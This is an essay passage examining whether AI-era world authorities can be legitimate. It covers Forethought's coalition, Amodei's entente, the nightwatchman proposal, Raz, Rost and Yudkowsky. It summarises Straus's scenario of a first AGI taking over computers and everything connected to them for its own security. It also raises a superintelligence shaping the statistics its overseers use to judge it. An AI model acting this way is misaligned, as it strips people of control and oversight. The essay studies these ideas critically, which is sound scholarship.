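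The coalition could also argue that nothing fairer was possible. Forethought says this too, while calling the choice of founders "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population". The philosopher G. A. Cohen observed that a sound argument can fail as a justification depending on who makes it. A kidnapper may truthfully tell parents that paying is the only way to get their child back, but that doesn't justify his demand, because he is the one who made it true. Similarly, a Dutch minister could honestly tell an Indonesian that the Americans would never accept a global vote, but an American president who said the same would only be stating his own intention.

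A third possible answer is that the founders are democracies, but so are France, Uruguay and Botswana, which are not on the list. Taiwan is a democracy and makes most of the world's advanced chips, but the draft does not make it a founder, so that China is more likely to join. The list favors countries with intelligence ties and control of the chip supply, as Plan A favors countries with nuclear weapons. Other countries may join later, but they would have to buy their votes, which poor countries could least afford.

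### The survey behind the 64 per cent

The reason Forethought ranks as most controversial is that a global democracy might be more likely to turn authoritarian. It cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 per cent of respondents approved of government by the army or by a strong leader. It says only 31 per cent did in the countries most likely to join a project.

Forethought lists 22 of the surveyed countries in a footnote. These are the countries in a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, minus the United States and Australia, so that survey is almost certainly the source. But Pew Research Center's *Who likes authoritarianism, and how do they want to change their government?* (2024) gives a median of 31 per cent across all 24 countries and does not contain the 64 per cent figure.

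Forethought may have weighted the countries by population. India has about two-fifths of the 24 countries' combined population, and 85 per cent of Indians approved of at least one of the two systems, so a weighted average would be far above the median. The 31 per cent for likely members could then be another weighted average that happens to equal Pew's median, or it could be a mistake. Forethought doesn't explain either number.

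Support was indeed higher in middle-income countries, reaching 77 per cent in Indonesia, but it is less clear that these people want to give up democracy. Pew's full report, *Representative Democracy Remains a Popular Ideal* (Wike, Fetterolf and colleagues, 2024), found solid majorities for representative democracy in every country, so many respondents must have approved of both. When Pew asked an open-ended question about how to improve democracy, hardly anyone proposed replacing it. The survey also asked about people's own countries, and an Indonesian who would like a strong leader at home may not want one in Washington.

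Even if the figures are accurate, they are a poor reason to withhold votes. In Britain, 47 per cent of people with below-median incomes supported one of the authoritarian systems, compared with 27 per cent of those with higher incomes, but no democrat would take the vote away from the poorer half of the country because of this.

### Amodei's entente

Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, had proposed a looser coalition, which he called an entente, in his essay "Machines of Loving Grace" (2024). Democracies would secure their supply of chips, build powerful AI quickly and keep chips from their adversaries. They would use their lead to become militarily superior, and would share the benefits of AI with countries that supported them. As more countries accepted this offer, the rest would become isolated, until even they preferred the benefits to continuing to compete.

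The offer to outsiders closely resembles Forethought's, but the entente has no board, voting rule or kill switches, so its weaker members would have no formal means of restraining the United States. But it doesn't require a single project, and several governments and companies might keep their own AI. Amodei presents it as a strategy for democracies, not a world government, but if it succeeded completely, its members could decide which weapons and AI every other country might have.

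Arena Magazine's *Life Liberty and Superintelligence*, which admires the essay, describes its vision as perhaps securing the "long-term hegemony of Western democracies". In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, Tegmark reports that some people privately call the strategy "hegemony" or "crush China", and argues that, ethics aside, it would harm American security. A critic in Current Affairs objects to dividing the world into good democracies and bad autocracies, and fears what the American government would do with such power.

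In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei partly answers that last objection. He still wants a democratic coalition strong enough to contain autocracies and "limit their AI totalitarian abuses", but he also lists democratic governments and AI companies among the dangers. He would forbid democracies to use AI for mass surveillance or mass propaganda at home, and he worries that a handful of people could command an army of drones without needing anyone else's cooperation. These limits would protect citizens of the coalition much better than outsiders. Chinese people, who Amodei points out have no voice in what their government does, would also have no voice in what the coalition did about it.

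He also considers a stronger position, that autocracy may no longer be acceptable once AI is powerful enough to make it permanent. The danger is serious, but a coalition that acted on this position would be deciding how other peoples may be governed, so Kleingeld's objection to forced liberation would apply.

By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) had made more room for agreement with rivals. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He proposed slowing down in three steps: putting outside evaluators inside each company, coordinating within the democracies, and then attempting to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as possible. He still wanted to preserve the American lead. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agreed that the United States could not simply stop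 while China continued, but asked how China would react if the Americans gained an overwhelming advantage. Forethought similarly worries that frightened outsiders might steal the model, neglect safety or bomb the data centres.

### Straus and the government that founds itself

Forethought and Amodei both assume that people will still be in charge of the AI. A commenter on Forethought's note thought this impossible. He argued that even an obedient superintelligence would lead to rule by AI, unless it deleted itself after showing the government how to prevent another.

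Ira Straus, a supporter of world federalism, expects AGI itself to found the world government. His *AI will create a World Government* (2025) argues that humans have failed for over a century to build a global authority that could control dangerous technology, but that an AGI that rapidly improved itself could build one, and would want to, for stability and its own security. A sequel on the same blog, *How an AGI will get control of the world* (CWPS, 2025), describes the first AGI taking over other computers, using them to control the machines they are connected to, and then extending its reach to everything else that matters.

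The sequel describes the resulting control as "omnipresent yet lite". The AGI would watch everything, including people's intentions, but would interfere only with real threats. Straus thinks this could be a totalitarian nightmare, a libertarian paradise or both. He doesn't expect democracy between humans and AGI, because giving such unequal beings equal votes would seem absurd. He proposes federalism instead, with humans running many of their own affairs and advising the AGI on the rest.

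Federalism is a misleading name for this. A Swiss canton or an American state has powers that the central government may not take away, and courts and voters to defend them. In Straus's version, humans would keep their powers only as long as the AGI let them. The sequel suggests checks and balances inside the AGI's own reasoning, and cites James Madison, who wanted the factions of a large republic to restrain one another. But the parts of a single AGI might not have conflicting interests, as Madison's factions of different people did.

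The prediction itself is also weaker than Straus suggests. He says that if AGI is possible, it is inevitable, because anything possible will happen given enough time. That doesn't follow if people can make AGI less likely each year, and the argument gives no reason to think that the first AGI will stay ahead of all others. The sequel rejects a balance between several AGIs, arguing that one would soon win, after a struggle that made it more ruthless.

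In his account, humans are left only with persuasion. He wants relatively benign developers to give the first AGI reasons to tolerate people, ones it will still find convincing after it has rewritten itself. One of his reasons is that nobody has settled what is good in itself, so a superintelligence should want to keep beings with different experience around to discuss it. A superintelligence might well agree, but it could have that discussion with a few thousand people without giving any of them a vote.

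## Many free societies under one enforcer: from Nozick to the nightwatchman proposal

Straus's AGI would watch everyone but interfere only with real threats. Other writers reach a similar arrangement out of concern for freedom. They want a world of many different societies, where nobody has to live by anyone else's idea of a good life. But such a world is safe only if an enforcer can stop one society from conquering the rest, and that enforcer must be stronger than any of them.

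### Nozick's framework

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick lists about forty people, including Moses, Elizabeth Taylor and Wittgenstein, and asks whether one kind of life could be best for all of them. He thinks not, and concludes that utopia must consist of many communities.

Nozick begins with a thought experiment in which anyone can create a world and its inhabitants by imagining them. The inhabitants have the same power and can leave to create worlds of their own. If a man imagines a world in which he is king, his subjects will soon leave, and Nozick does not allow him to imagine subjects who want nothing better. A world is stable only if none of its members can think of another lasting world they would rather live in.

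Real people can't create worlds, but Nozick's "framework for utopia" lets them freely found, join and leave communities. A community may share all property or ban certain books because its members have chosen to live there, but Nozick thinks no state may impose such rules.

The framework needs a central protector, which Nozick identifies with the minimal state. It stops communities from invading one another, settles their disputes and enforces each person's right to leave. Nozick admits that enforcing this right is complicated, because someone who leaves may owe the community for her education or may be escaping a punishment, and because children must learn that other ways of life exist. *Nozick's Utopia and the Problem of Children* adds that parents in an isolated community might educate their children so badly that the children couldn't manage anywhere else, a problem Nozick leaves unresolved.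 He also sets aside the question of how to control the protector, saying he has nothing to add to the usual literature on federations and checks and balances.

The right to leave is a weaker test of a community than the thought experiment suggests. Bader points out in *The framework for utopia* that people in Nozick's imaginary worlds can leave without expense or hardship, so those who stay must be content. Real people may stay because moving is expensive or because someone is coercing them. Nozick recognized part of this problem. He wrote that telling a dissatisfied member to leave is harsher than telling her not to join, since she may have spent her life in a community that has changed around her. He suggested that people could sign contracts when they join that would compensate them for such changes.

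### The duties of UniGov

Scott Alexander, who later worked on AI 2027 and Plan A, told a similar story in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014). A wizard discovers an empty archipelago and gives a free ship to any group large enough to start a colony. Conservative Christians, social justice activists and dieters who can't resist doughnuts each found a community with its own charter. After a while the wizard brings the communities into a united government, UniGov, which has five main duties:

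1. It commands an army, to which every community contributes, and crushes anyone who invades a neighbour.
2. It makes communities stop doing things that harm others across a border, such as emitting too much carbon.
3. It stops communities from sending unwanted ideas to one another. Nobody may import televisions into a community that has chosen to live without them.
4. It protects the right to leave, especially for children. Every child takes a class from a UniGov teacher about the other communities and how to reach them. If a girl in the Christian community turns out to be an atheist and a lesbian, she can go to a UniGov embassy and get a free flight out. If her community tries to stop her, UniGov destroys it.
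5. It collects taxes. Parents who use a high-tax community's good schools and then move away may have to pay extra.

Besides protecting the right to leave, Alexander's UniGov handles defence, climate policy, broadcasting, taxation and part of every child's schooling. Alexander still thinks it "does very very little", and *Urgent Coordination Problems Require Narrow Mandates* describes its mandate even more narrowly, as protecting the right to leave.

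Some of these duties can conflict. Suppose the girl writes to her younger brother about her new life. Her letter might be the kind of outside influence her old community has a right to keep out, or the kind of information UniGov wants every child to have. UniGov would have to decide, and Alexander's story includes no higher court to review its decision.

The settlers chose their ships and charters, so they gave actual consent to their own communities. UniGov came later, on the wizard's initiative, and the story doesn't say whether anyone voted on it. UniGov's citizens are intensely patriotic, which would make it legitimate in Weber's sense.

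Alexander doubted that the plan would work in practice. There is no empty archipelago, and people seldom use the exit rights they already have. Americans can choose among fifty states with different taxes, schools and gun laws, but few move for political reasons, because they have jobs, friends and families where they are.

### A nightwatchman on every probe

Space could supply the empty land that Alexander's plan lacks. In August 2026 Forethought took up a suggestion from the AI 2040 space supplement and proposed an enforcer for every colony. The nightwatchman proposal is named after Nozick's "nightwatchman state", which only protects people from violence, theft and broken contracts.

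An ordinary state can punish a crime after it happens, but across space this would be too slow. If an aggressor conquered a galaxy, its neighbours might not find out for millions of years, and each would prefer to let another respond. Even if every star system could defend itself, one reckless system could still do enormous harm. It might waste resources racing to claim more, create suffering on an astronomical scale, or trigger false vacuum decay, a hypothetical process that would destroy everything in a bubble expanding at the speed of light. Forethought thinks that among billions of galaxies, some colony would be bound to do one of these things.

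The nightwatchman would work roughly like this:

1. Every probe that leaves the solar system carries a superintelligence as its nightwatchman.
2. At the destination, the superintelligence keeps a decisive strategic advantage over the colony. It watches large factories and any new superintelligence that might challenge it.
3. It enforces a universal code. Colonists must respect property rights, and they may not destroy the universe or create astronomical suffering.
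4. It lets no probe leave for another star without a copy of itself.
5. In everything else, the colonists govern themselves.

The nightwatchman could also enforce contracts for people who asked it to. In Forethought's example, Earl on Earth agrees to spend resources on something that Andy in the Andromeda galaxy values, and Andy agrees to run digital copies of Earl. Without a nightwatchman, Andy could cheat for two million years before Earl found out. Of all the nightwatchman's work, this would have the clearest consent, since both sides would have chosen it. Forethought is less sure about letting it collect taxes for public goods.

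Forethought describes several drawbacks. A bad code could lock in a mistake and block moral progress, while a code that was too loose would let dangerous actors evade or rewrite it. If all the nightwatchmen shared a bug, every colony would be in danger at once. Using different designs would reduce this risk, but each new design might have its own flaw. The surveillance would also make life worse for people who value privacy or self-determination.

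The nightwatchmen could limit that last drawback by switching themselves off after people had settled every reachable star system, ideally once the galaxies had drifted too far apart to affect one another. Forethought thinks most lives might be lived after that point. But the shutdown would come billions of years from now, too late to help the early colonists, and colonies could cause extreme suffering once the nightwatchmen were gone.

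Forethought wouldn't trust any present government with such power, because technology that catches terrorists can also catch dissidents. It would probably oppose its own proposal without strong guarantees that the nightwatchman would enforce only the narrow code. This condition is sensible, but meeting it wouldn't give anyone the right to write the code.

(*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* puts a similar guardian to work much sooner, in the dangerous period around the arrival of superintelligence. Its author learned afterwards that Eric Drexler and David Dalrymple had considered nearly the same idea in 2022.)

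### Who the "legitimate authorities" are

The nightwatchmen would accept changes to their rules from "legitimate authorities". Forethought gives the example of a vote by everyone to add a new prohibition. If the voters included people in Andromeda, about 2.5 million light years away, sending them the proposal and getting their votes back would take about five million years. In that time, a colony that could copy its citizens could make enough copies to form a majority.

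Each nightwatchman would need a rule for telling a lawful update from a forgery or a usurper's command. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called this a rule of recognition, and thought every legal system depended on one. People don't always agree on how to apply such a rule. In 1378 the same cardinals elected two popes within six months, and for almost forty years different countries obeyed different popes. If two rival parliaments sent the nightwatchmen opposite instructions, some nightwatchmen might obey one parliament and some the other.

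Whoever wrote the rule of recognition would therefore hold constituent power over every later colony. They would also need power on Earth first, because a single probe that left without a nightwatchman could found a colony outside the system. Forethought suggests delaying the probes until people have thought carefully about the code, and perhaps until technology is nearly mature. Some authority would have to keep every government and company from launching in the meantime. The proposal therefore presupposes a world government, at least over spaceflight, even though it seems to need no galactic capital. Forethought acknowledges that the proposal leaves many questions of governance open, including how people would choose the prohibitions.

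### Whether a narrow mandate needs less consent

The best argument that it does is self-defence. A man who stores explosives in a block of flats can't complain that he never agreed to let his neighbours remove them. If one colony's experiment could destroy every galaxy within reach, the people in those galaxies would seem to have a similar right to stop it.

Nozick used related reasoning to justify the minimal state to people who had never joined it. He imagined a protection company that comes to dominate an area where a few "independents" still enforce their own rights. The company may stop them from using unreliable methods against its clients, but it must compensate them, for example by protecting them too. The hard cases arise when an independent only risks violating someone's rights, as Reason's *Anarchy, State and Utopia* explains. *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s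 Attempt to Justify the State* (2026) argues that his justification fails at every step.

Even if Nozick was right, his argument would not fully justify a nightwatchman. Nozick's independents lose only their risky methods of enforcement, while colonists would live under permanent surveillance whether or not they had done anything risky. They would get protection in return, but if star systems can easily defend themselves, the main benefit would be safety from rare catastrophes.

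The amount of agreement the code needs also depends on what it prohibits. Nearly everyone would accept a ban on destroying the universe, though physicists might disagree about which experiments were dangerous. A ban on astronomical suffering would require agreement about what counts as suffering. A commenter discussing *AI 2040 Plan A* quotes the space supplement's admission that an advanced superintelligence might need some thought to work out the exact limits of torture and slavery.

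Suppose colonists want to cover ten thousand planets with savannah like the Serengeti, where hyenas eat zebras alive and many young animals starve. The colonists would see this as conservation, but others would object that it creates suffering on an enormous scale. The nightwatchman would have to decide whether to allow it, and nobody in the colony could overrule that decision.

Property rights raise a different problem, because the nightwatchmen would protect whatever division of space existed when the probes left. If a few buyers already owned most of the galaxies, a minimal government would be protecting that inequality.

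A mandate can also expand while its wording stays the same. The American Constitution lets Congress regulate commerce among the states. In 1942 the Supreme Court held that this power covered wheat that an Ohio farmer, Roscoe Filburn, had grown for use on his own farm, because many farmers doing the same would affect the national market. A nightwatchman could reason in the same way that many individually harmless laboratories together made a catastrophe more likely. The nightwatchman's founders could set limits that no interpretation or update could exceed, but this would lock in their judgement more firmly.

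A mandate can also be too narrow. The universal code, as Forethought lists it, contains no right to leave, which Nozick and Alexander both considered essential. A dictator could oppress a single planet without causing astronomical suffering, and the nightwatchman would presumably stop the neighbours from invading to free his subjects. The founders could add a right to leave, but the nightwatchman would then have to monitor how colonies treated individuals. *The Right to Emigrate* (Sharp, 2023) bases that right on protecting basic rights, realising core freedoms and promoting social equality. A right to leave would help people escape the dictator but not the nightwatchman, because there would be a copy of it wherever they went.

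A narrow mandate reduces how much people must agree about the good life. But a nightwatchman enforcing three rules could overpower a colony as easily as one enforcing three thousand, so the colonists would have as strong a claim to help decide who could change the rules and who judged disputes about them.

### Ramsahoye's revision of Nozick

Force is not the only way one society can absorb others. Ramsahoye (2026), in *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia*, worries that AI will make persuasion so effective that a single culture could take over the world. He calls a world of many utopias a "meta-utopia" and asks how well its cultures could preserve themselves and how easily people and ideas could move between them. This gives four possible futures:

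| | Closed borders | Open borders |
|---|---|---|
| Cultures that keep their identity | Enclosure: people can't leave the society they are in | Meta-utopia: people move freely and many cultures survive |
| Cultures that lose their identity | Collapse: societies stagnate in isolation | Takeover: one culture replaces the rest |

In his section, Aaron Aggarwal describes what he calls the symmetry problem. A community that filters information and closes its borders is safer from takeover, but it also traps its members and suppresses dissent. Opening the borders frees them but lets the dominant culture in. The same tension already existed between UniGov's third and fourth duties. Aggarwal thinks a good outcome depends on whether defences can be selective, which he leaves as an open empirical question.

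Ramsahoye concludes that sovereign states must become something like a democratic world federation. The federation would protect free movement, let dissatisfied groups found new societies, and contain cultures with strong "universalist, or expansionist tendencies". If persuasion became stronger than the defences against it, he would exclude such cultures from the federation or even eliminate them.

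This gives the centre far more power than Nozick's protector had. Nozick distinguished imperialistic utopians, who would force everyone into one way of life, from missionary ones, who would only try to persuade them, and he welcomed the missionaries. Christianity and Islam both seek converts and together include more than half of humanity, so Ramsahoye's federation would have to decide when their preaching counted as expansion.

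He wants the transition to be voluntary but makes an exception for regimes that won't let their people leave. The federation might have to dismantle those regimes by targeted, nonviolent means. The bloodless coup that American and Chinese AIs arrange in AI 2027 might be an example of such means.

For decisions between cultures, Ramsahoye recommends the Internet Government, an early-stage Society Library project that would represent perspectives instead of people. He calls it a variation on UniGov and suggests that AI agents could speak for each culture. This might give small cultures a better hearing than majority voting does. But a Catholic feminist in Manila could find that neither the Catholic agent nor the feminist one spoke for her, and the plan gives her no vote to remove either.

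### Liberalism without a single enforcer

The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib think existing institutions can manage the transition if people adapt them. Their *Liberalism Forever* (2026) defends markets under democratic government, even for a civilisation spread across much of the reachable universe. They point out that Marx correctly saw harmful tendencies in early capitalism but wrongly predicted a crisis, because he didn't foresee how liberal societies would respond. Voters only have to notice that things are going badly and remove the people in charge, without knowing the best policy in advance.

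Goldstein and Salib imagine many levels of federation, with fewer common rules at each wider level. Some planets would govern themselves almost entirely, while societies across large parts of space would agree on basic rules for peaceful relations. This resembles Nozick's framework, except that the members would make the common rules by agreement and nobody would need an unchallengeable machine.

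They also doubt that a single institution would come to dominate the world. None ever has, and they don't see why people in a society with elections and separate powers would agree to create one. That is a good objection to plans that depend on everyone's agreement, but the Oversight Committee in AI 2027 gains such power inside a democracy without public approval.

Goldstein and Salib criticise some proposals as "faint-hearted" liberalism because they sound liberal but might require illiberal measures. One of their two examples is the "long reflection", a period of perhaps centuries in which humanity would work out its values before doing anything irreversible. An economy growing at 3 per cent a year would be about 360 times larger after 200 years, so somebody would have to hold back growth to keep society from changing radically during the reflection. They ask whether a long reflection would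 also require a ban on space colonisation. Forethought's delay before launching probes raises the same difficulty.

Their case is weakest on harms that spread without limit. They argue that most harmful side effects are local, that better technology will make bargaining easier, and that courts and taxes can deal with much of the rest. These methods work for pollution or car crashes because people survive to bargain or sue, but they wouldn't work for false vacuum decay, which would destroy victims and courts alike without warning. A federation that covered large parts of space, but not all of it, would also leave dangerous colonies outside its rules.

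If no such weapon is possible, their federation looks better than the nightwatchmen, since it could keep most of the peace without giving one machine control of every colony. The federation would still have to decide what to do about a cruel society that refused to join.

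## Whether good results or hypothetical consent can replace actual consent

AI 2027's Oversight Committee, Forethought's coalition and the nightwatchmen would all have power over people who never agreed to it. Their defenders could say this doesn't matter if the authority governs very well, or if people would agree to it once they properly understood it. Both defences are much older than AI, but a superintelligence seems to strengthen them, since it might govern better than any human and predict what people would think after long reflection.

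### Raz's service conception

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz asked in *The Problem of Authority* (2006) what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. His answer is that an authority is legitimate when it serves its subjects. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, sets out three conditions:

1. Normal justification: people act better on the reasons they already have if they try to follow the authority's orders than if they don't.
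2. Independence: in the matter at hand, acting well is more important than deciding for oneself.
3. Dependence: the authority bases its orders on its subjects' reasons, not on purposes of its own.

An order that meets these conditions replaces the subject's own weighing of those reasons. If harbour control tells the ferry pilot to wait outside the channel, she should wait rather than weigh the order against her own view of the traffic. Harbour control can see every ship, and pilots who second-guessed it would cause collisions. Consent plays a very small part in this theory. It can legitimize a government that narrowly misses the standard, but not a bad one.

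Suppose a superintelligence has reliably improved lives for thirty years. It easily meets the first condition in medicine, shipping and disarmament. Whether it meets the third depends on its aims. If it keeps people healthy only because healthy people are easier to manage, it fails, even though its patients recover just as well. The second condition rules out orders about whom to marry or what to believe, and perhaps about how a town should look. Under Raz's theory, the superintelligence would therefore have authority over some subjects and not others, much less than most benevolent rulers in fiction have.

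Raz later added that people must be able to know that an authority is legitimate. Kirby finds that Raz's writings conflict on whether people must also believe it is. If they must, the superintelligence has no authority over a sincere sceptic, however good its record. If belief isn't required, it can have authority over someone who sees no reason to trust it. She would then no longer be relying on her own judgement, which Raz said people under authority could still do. Asimov's Machines, which hide what they are doing, could be legitimate only if belief isn't required.

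### Experts and bosses

Scott Hershovitz argues in *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* that Raz's normal justification test misses what makes a democracy legitimate, which is that the people who must obey the laws also help to make them. A rational and expert dictator might also pass the test. *The Limits of Razian Authority* considers this objection stronger than the complaint that Raz sets no limits on what an authority may order.

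Darwall objects in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* (2011) that better compliance is the wrong kind of reason for authority. The ferry pilot might sail more safely if she obeyed a retired captain who radioed her from his balcony. That would be a good reason to listen to him, but he would have no right to demand that she obey or to punish her if she didn't.

David Estlund, as Rost recounts, uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the mistake of thinking that knowing better makes someone the boss. One of his reasons for calling it a mistake is that people can reasonably disagree about who the experts are. A superintelligence that had cured every cancer would largely settle that disagreement in medicine, but not for decisions that also depend on values. Two farmers could accept its forecast of what a dam would do to their valley and still disagree about whether cheap electricity was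 worth losing a village.

The argument from results also works only if the results depend on the machine's power. The pilot's mother needed the machine's knowledge of cancer, which an elected government could have used just as well. But a government that distrusts its neighbours may not disarm on advice alone. So the argument is strongest for preventing war and similar disasters, and weak for most of the other benefits in hopeful stories.

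John Rawls argues that because political power is backed by force, it is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens can endorse for reasons they share. A ban on building missiles could meet this standard, because anyone can understand the reason for it. An order to move forty million people inland might not, if the full explanation depended on calculations that nobody could follow. A defender of the order could reply that people need to share reasons only for the procedure, a reading of Rawls that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. People might accept a superintelligent judge as they accept a court whose judgments they never read, but they would still need understandable reasons to trust that judge.

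Philip Pettit, the philosopher of non-domination, separates good results from legitimacy. He considers a state just if the order it imposes secures its citizens' freedom from domination by one another. Its legitimacy depends on how it imposes that order, and requires that citizens share control of the state equally. The pilot could therefore live under very fair laws and still have an illegitimate ruler.

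### Rost's six conditions

Rost combines several of these theories into a test for any artificial authority. His main case, milder than the pilot's protector, is a superintelligence with one limited job, such as checking compliance with a treaty. Ordinary governments keep all their other powers, can suspend or dissolve the system, and must renew its mandate periodically. Rost assumes that the machine at least tries to do its job. He explicitly excludes world government, but even this limited authority fails most of his conditions.

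| Condition | What it requires | Result for the superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | A defensible right to rule, with reasons people can assess | Fails, and calls for new political theory |
| Accountability | Somebody can examine, question and penalise it | Fails for now, but better technology might help |
| Corrigibility | People can correct it or shut it down | Unsolved, but better technology might help |
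| Non-domination | People can effectively contest its decisions | Fails, and calls for new political theory |
| Subsidiarity | It acts only where lower levels of government can't | Fails, but better institutions might help |
| Resilience | Society can cope if it breaks down | Fails, but better institutions might help |

Rost explains the pattern by what he calls cognitive comparability. Theories of government assume, usually tacitly, that rulers and ruled have roughly similar minds. In Rawls's theory, citizens must be able to follow the reasons for a law. In Pettit's they must be able to recognise arbitrary interference, and in Raz's they must be able to judge an authority's record. Even when a central bank is secretive, legislators can question its governor and appoint a replacement. A superintelligence could defeat all these checks at once, because each depends on overseers who can judge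 the work they oversee.

In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates whether an offender will commit another crime, but restricted its use because the company kept its method secret. Such secrecy is a smaller problem because a company can publish its method, whereas a superintelligence's reasoning might remain incomprehensible even to people with full access to it.

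Rost judges his machine by democratic and republican theories, so it is fair to ask whether it could ever have passed. He answers that human institutions get mixed results under the same conditions. The conditions can therefore tell institutions apart, but someone who cares only about results could still reject them. Rost's better answer to that person is that even a government that bases its claim to rule on results needs someone else to check them. A superintelligence could influence the statistics that people use to judge it, and it would change the world so much that nobody could say how things would have gone without it. The pilot knows that her mother is alive, but she can't tell whether her country would have done better under another government.

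Rost's case involves only one AI, but he accepts that several AIs could check one another. People might then judge a superintelligence with the help of its rivals, though they would need some way to tell whether the rivals were honest.

### When deference has no conditions

*AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) considers whether an AI that understood people's preferences in detail could replace voting. Revel and Pénigaud object that democratic authorisation is conditional. Voters lend power to people who are roughly their equals, and take it back when they think those people have judged badly. If everyone regards the ruler as superintelligent, nobody seems qualified to say that it has judged badly, so the authorisation becomes unconditional and people defer to the ruler blindly.

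This is a real danger, but people can avoid it if they don't have to prove that they know better. A patient doesn't need a medical degree to refuse an operation, and her surgeon doesn't have to agree with her. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) favours a definition of epistemic authority that ties it to a particular person, domain and goal. People could therefore trust an AI completely about what a dam would do and still vote on whether to build it. A constitution could likewise let them dismiss the AI without giving a reason. Revel and Pénigaud's argument is strongest against a system that lets people overrule the AI only after showing that it was wrong.

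### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) sets out the most detailed plan for using hypothetical consent. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, wanted to know what goal programmers should give a superintelligence. He begins with Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, when the diamond is actually in box B. Handing Fred box A would do what he asked without giving him what he wants.

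Yudkowsky proposes that an AI should do for humanity what a helpful friend would do for Fred:

1. The AI models people's minds in as much detail as it needs.
2. It predicts what they would want if they had more knowledge, could think faster, were closer to their own ideals, and had matured further in one another's company.
3. It estimates how far to trust each prediction. A person's wishes may be unpredictable or contradictory, or so far from her present opinions that she would find them incomprehensible.
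4. It looks for wishes that agree. This isn't a simple majority vote, because a strong, clear preference of 10 per cent of humanity might cancel out a weak, confused preference of 60 per cent.
5. It acts where there is enough agreement, and requires less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Where people's future choices are still open, it leaves them open. If their wishes are too chaotic to predict, it stops safely.
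6. People's predicted wishes can replace the whole system with a constitution, a legislature, a different AI or nothing at all.

Yudkowsky was still changing his mind as he wrote. By the end of one section he doubted the rules in the fourth and fifth steps, because a system that always had to compromise might never escape its programmers' mistakes.

He expected much disagreement to disappear in the second step, since some of it rests on factual errors. He also thought that hatreds would cancel out, because two hostile peoples each want the other to suffer, while goodwill would add up, because those who wish everyone well all want the same thing. Still, he admitted that 80 per cent of humanity might be selfish even after extrapolation, and might vote to exclude the other 20 per cent. He refused to prevent this with a bill of rights. If he wrote down ten rights, he said, he would get at least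 three wrong, and imposing them would amount to taking over the world. His main safeguard was a possible "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and could only approve it or switch the AI off.

As a goal for an AI, this is much fairer than the private wishes of a committee, because it includes everyone. But the programmers would still decide how to model people and in what order to apply the steps. Yudkowsky would let them try about three versions if the first gave a bad result. Revel and Pénigaud argue that a people has no single will independent of the procedure used to find it. If they are right, different versions could produce different "wills of humanity", and the programmers would hold a good deal of constituent power.

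### Predicting agreement and getting it

Yudkowsky applies a stricter rule to humans than to AI. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his disagreement is final, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's deeper wishes while Fred protests. His reason is that people are bad at predicting one another's wishes and too fond of meddling. This treats consent mainly as protection against bad guesses, so a good enough predictor would make it unnecessary.

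But consent also gives permission, which a correct prediction of consent can't do. Suppose a buyer's software correctly predicts that a homeowner will sell him her house in June. If he moves in during March, he is trespassing, even if she would have agreed to sell then had he asked. Until she signs, she may refuse for a foolish reason or for none. Likewise, a superintelligence that correctly predicted that eight billion people would consent to a world government would still not have permission from any of them.

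According to the abstract on PhilArchive, Cynthia Stark argued in 2000 that hypothetical consent can make a government legitimate but cannot create a duty to obey it. On that view, the machine might be entitled to use force against the pilot even though she would have no duty to obey it. Levitov, in *Legitimacy beyond Consent* (2010), objects to purely hypothetical justification because it treats the beliefs of the people being coerced as secondary.

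Estlund calls his own theory normative consent. In his example, a flight attendant tells an unhurt passenger to help the injured after a plane crash, and the passenger refuses. Estlund argues that the refusal is wrong and therefore doesn't free the passenger from her authority. A government that refused to let inspectors into a laboratory capable of starting a pandemic might be in the same position. This is a better argument for a world authority than a prediction that everyone would agree, but it works only where refusal would clearly be wrong. It wouldn't justify overruling a country that had given up its weapons and wanted to run its own schools.

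Hypothetical consent is also reasonable when nobody can ask for actual consent. Surgeons operate on an unconscious patient because she would presumably agree, but when she wakes up they have to ask her about the next operation. Yudkowsky sometimes describes his proposal this way, as "emergency first aid" that would give humanity time to mature and eventually vote directly. He also writes that the extrapolated volition "has no moral authority" and that he would feel no obligation to change his mind if it disagreed with him, so he didn't think it would confer a right to rule.

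Outside an emergency, even very large numbers of people can be asked for their consent. More than 640 million people voted in India's 2024 election, which was held over six weeks. A world vote would be harder to hold, especially under dictatorships, but a machine able to model every human mind could presumably help organise one.

### Few states began with consent

A defender of an unfounded authority can still cite Hume's objection that almost every state began in violence. If actual consent at the founding were essential, hardly any government would be legitimate. (Simmons accepts something close to that conclusion.)

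Locke's theory leaves some room for a government to become legitimate after starting without proper consent. Rawls distinguished two kinds of consent in the theory, one for founding a government and another for joining or continuing it. American occupation officials drafted Japan's constitution in about a week in February 1946, and the Japanese never voted on it in a referendum. But they could criticise it freely after the occupation ended, elect parties that wanted to change it, and compare it with other countries' constitutions. They left it unamended for more than 75 years, perhaps partly because an amendment requires two-thirds of both houses and a referendum, but this is still good evidence that they accepted it.

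Hume's point applies better to people who inherit a government than to people who create one. People living in France today didn't choose how the French state began, and can only decide whether to keep or change it. The founders of a world authority could still ask people for their consent before creating it. A permanent world government would also lack the outside correctives that Bostrom described, so it would need a better founding than France did.

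### Ratification after the fact

Perhaps a superintelligence could take power in an emergency and ask for approval later. Rost warns that this is a likely way for a limited authority to grow. During a pandemic or a financial collapse, the authority exceeds its mandate, succeeds, and gets approval from a grateful public. That approval might be sincere, but the authority would have helped to shape it, which is also the weakness of Core Central's late vote.

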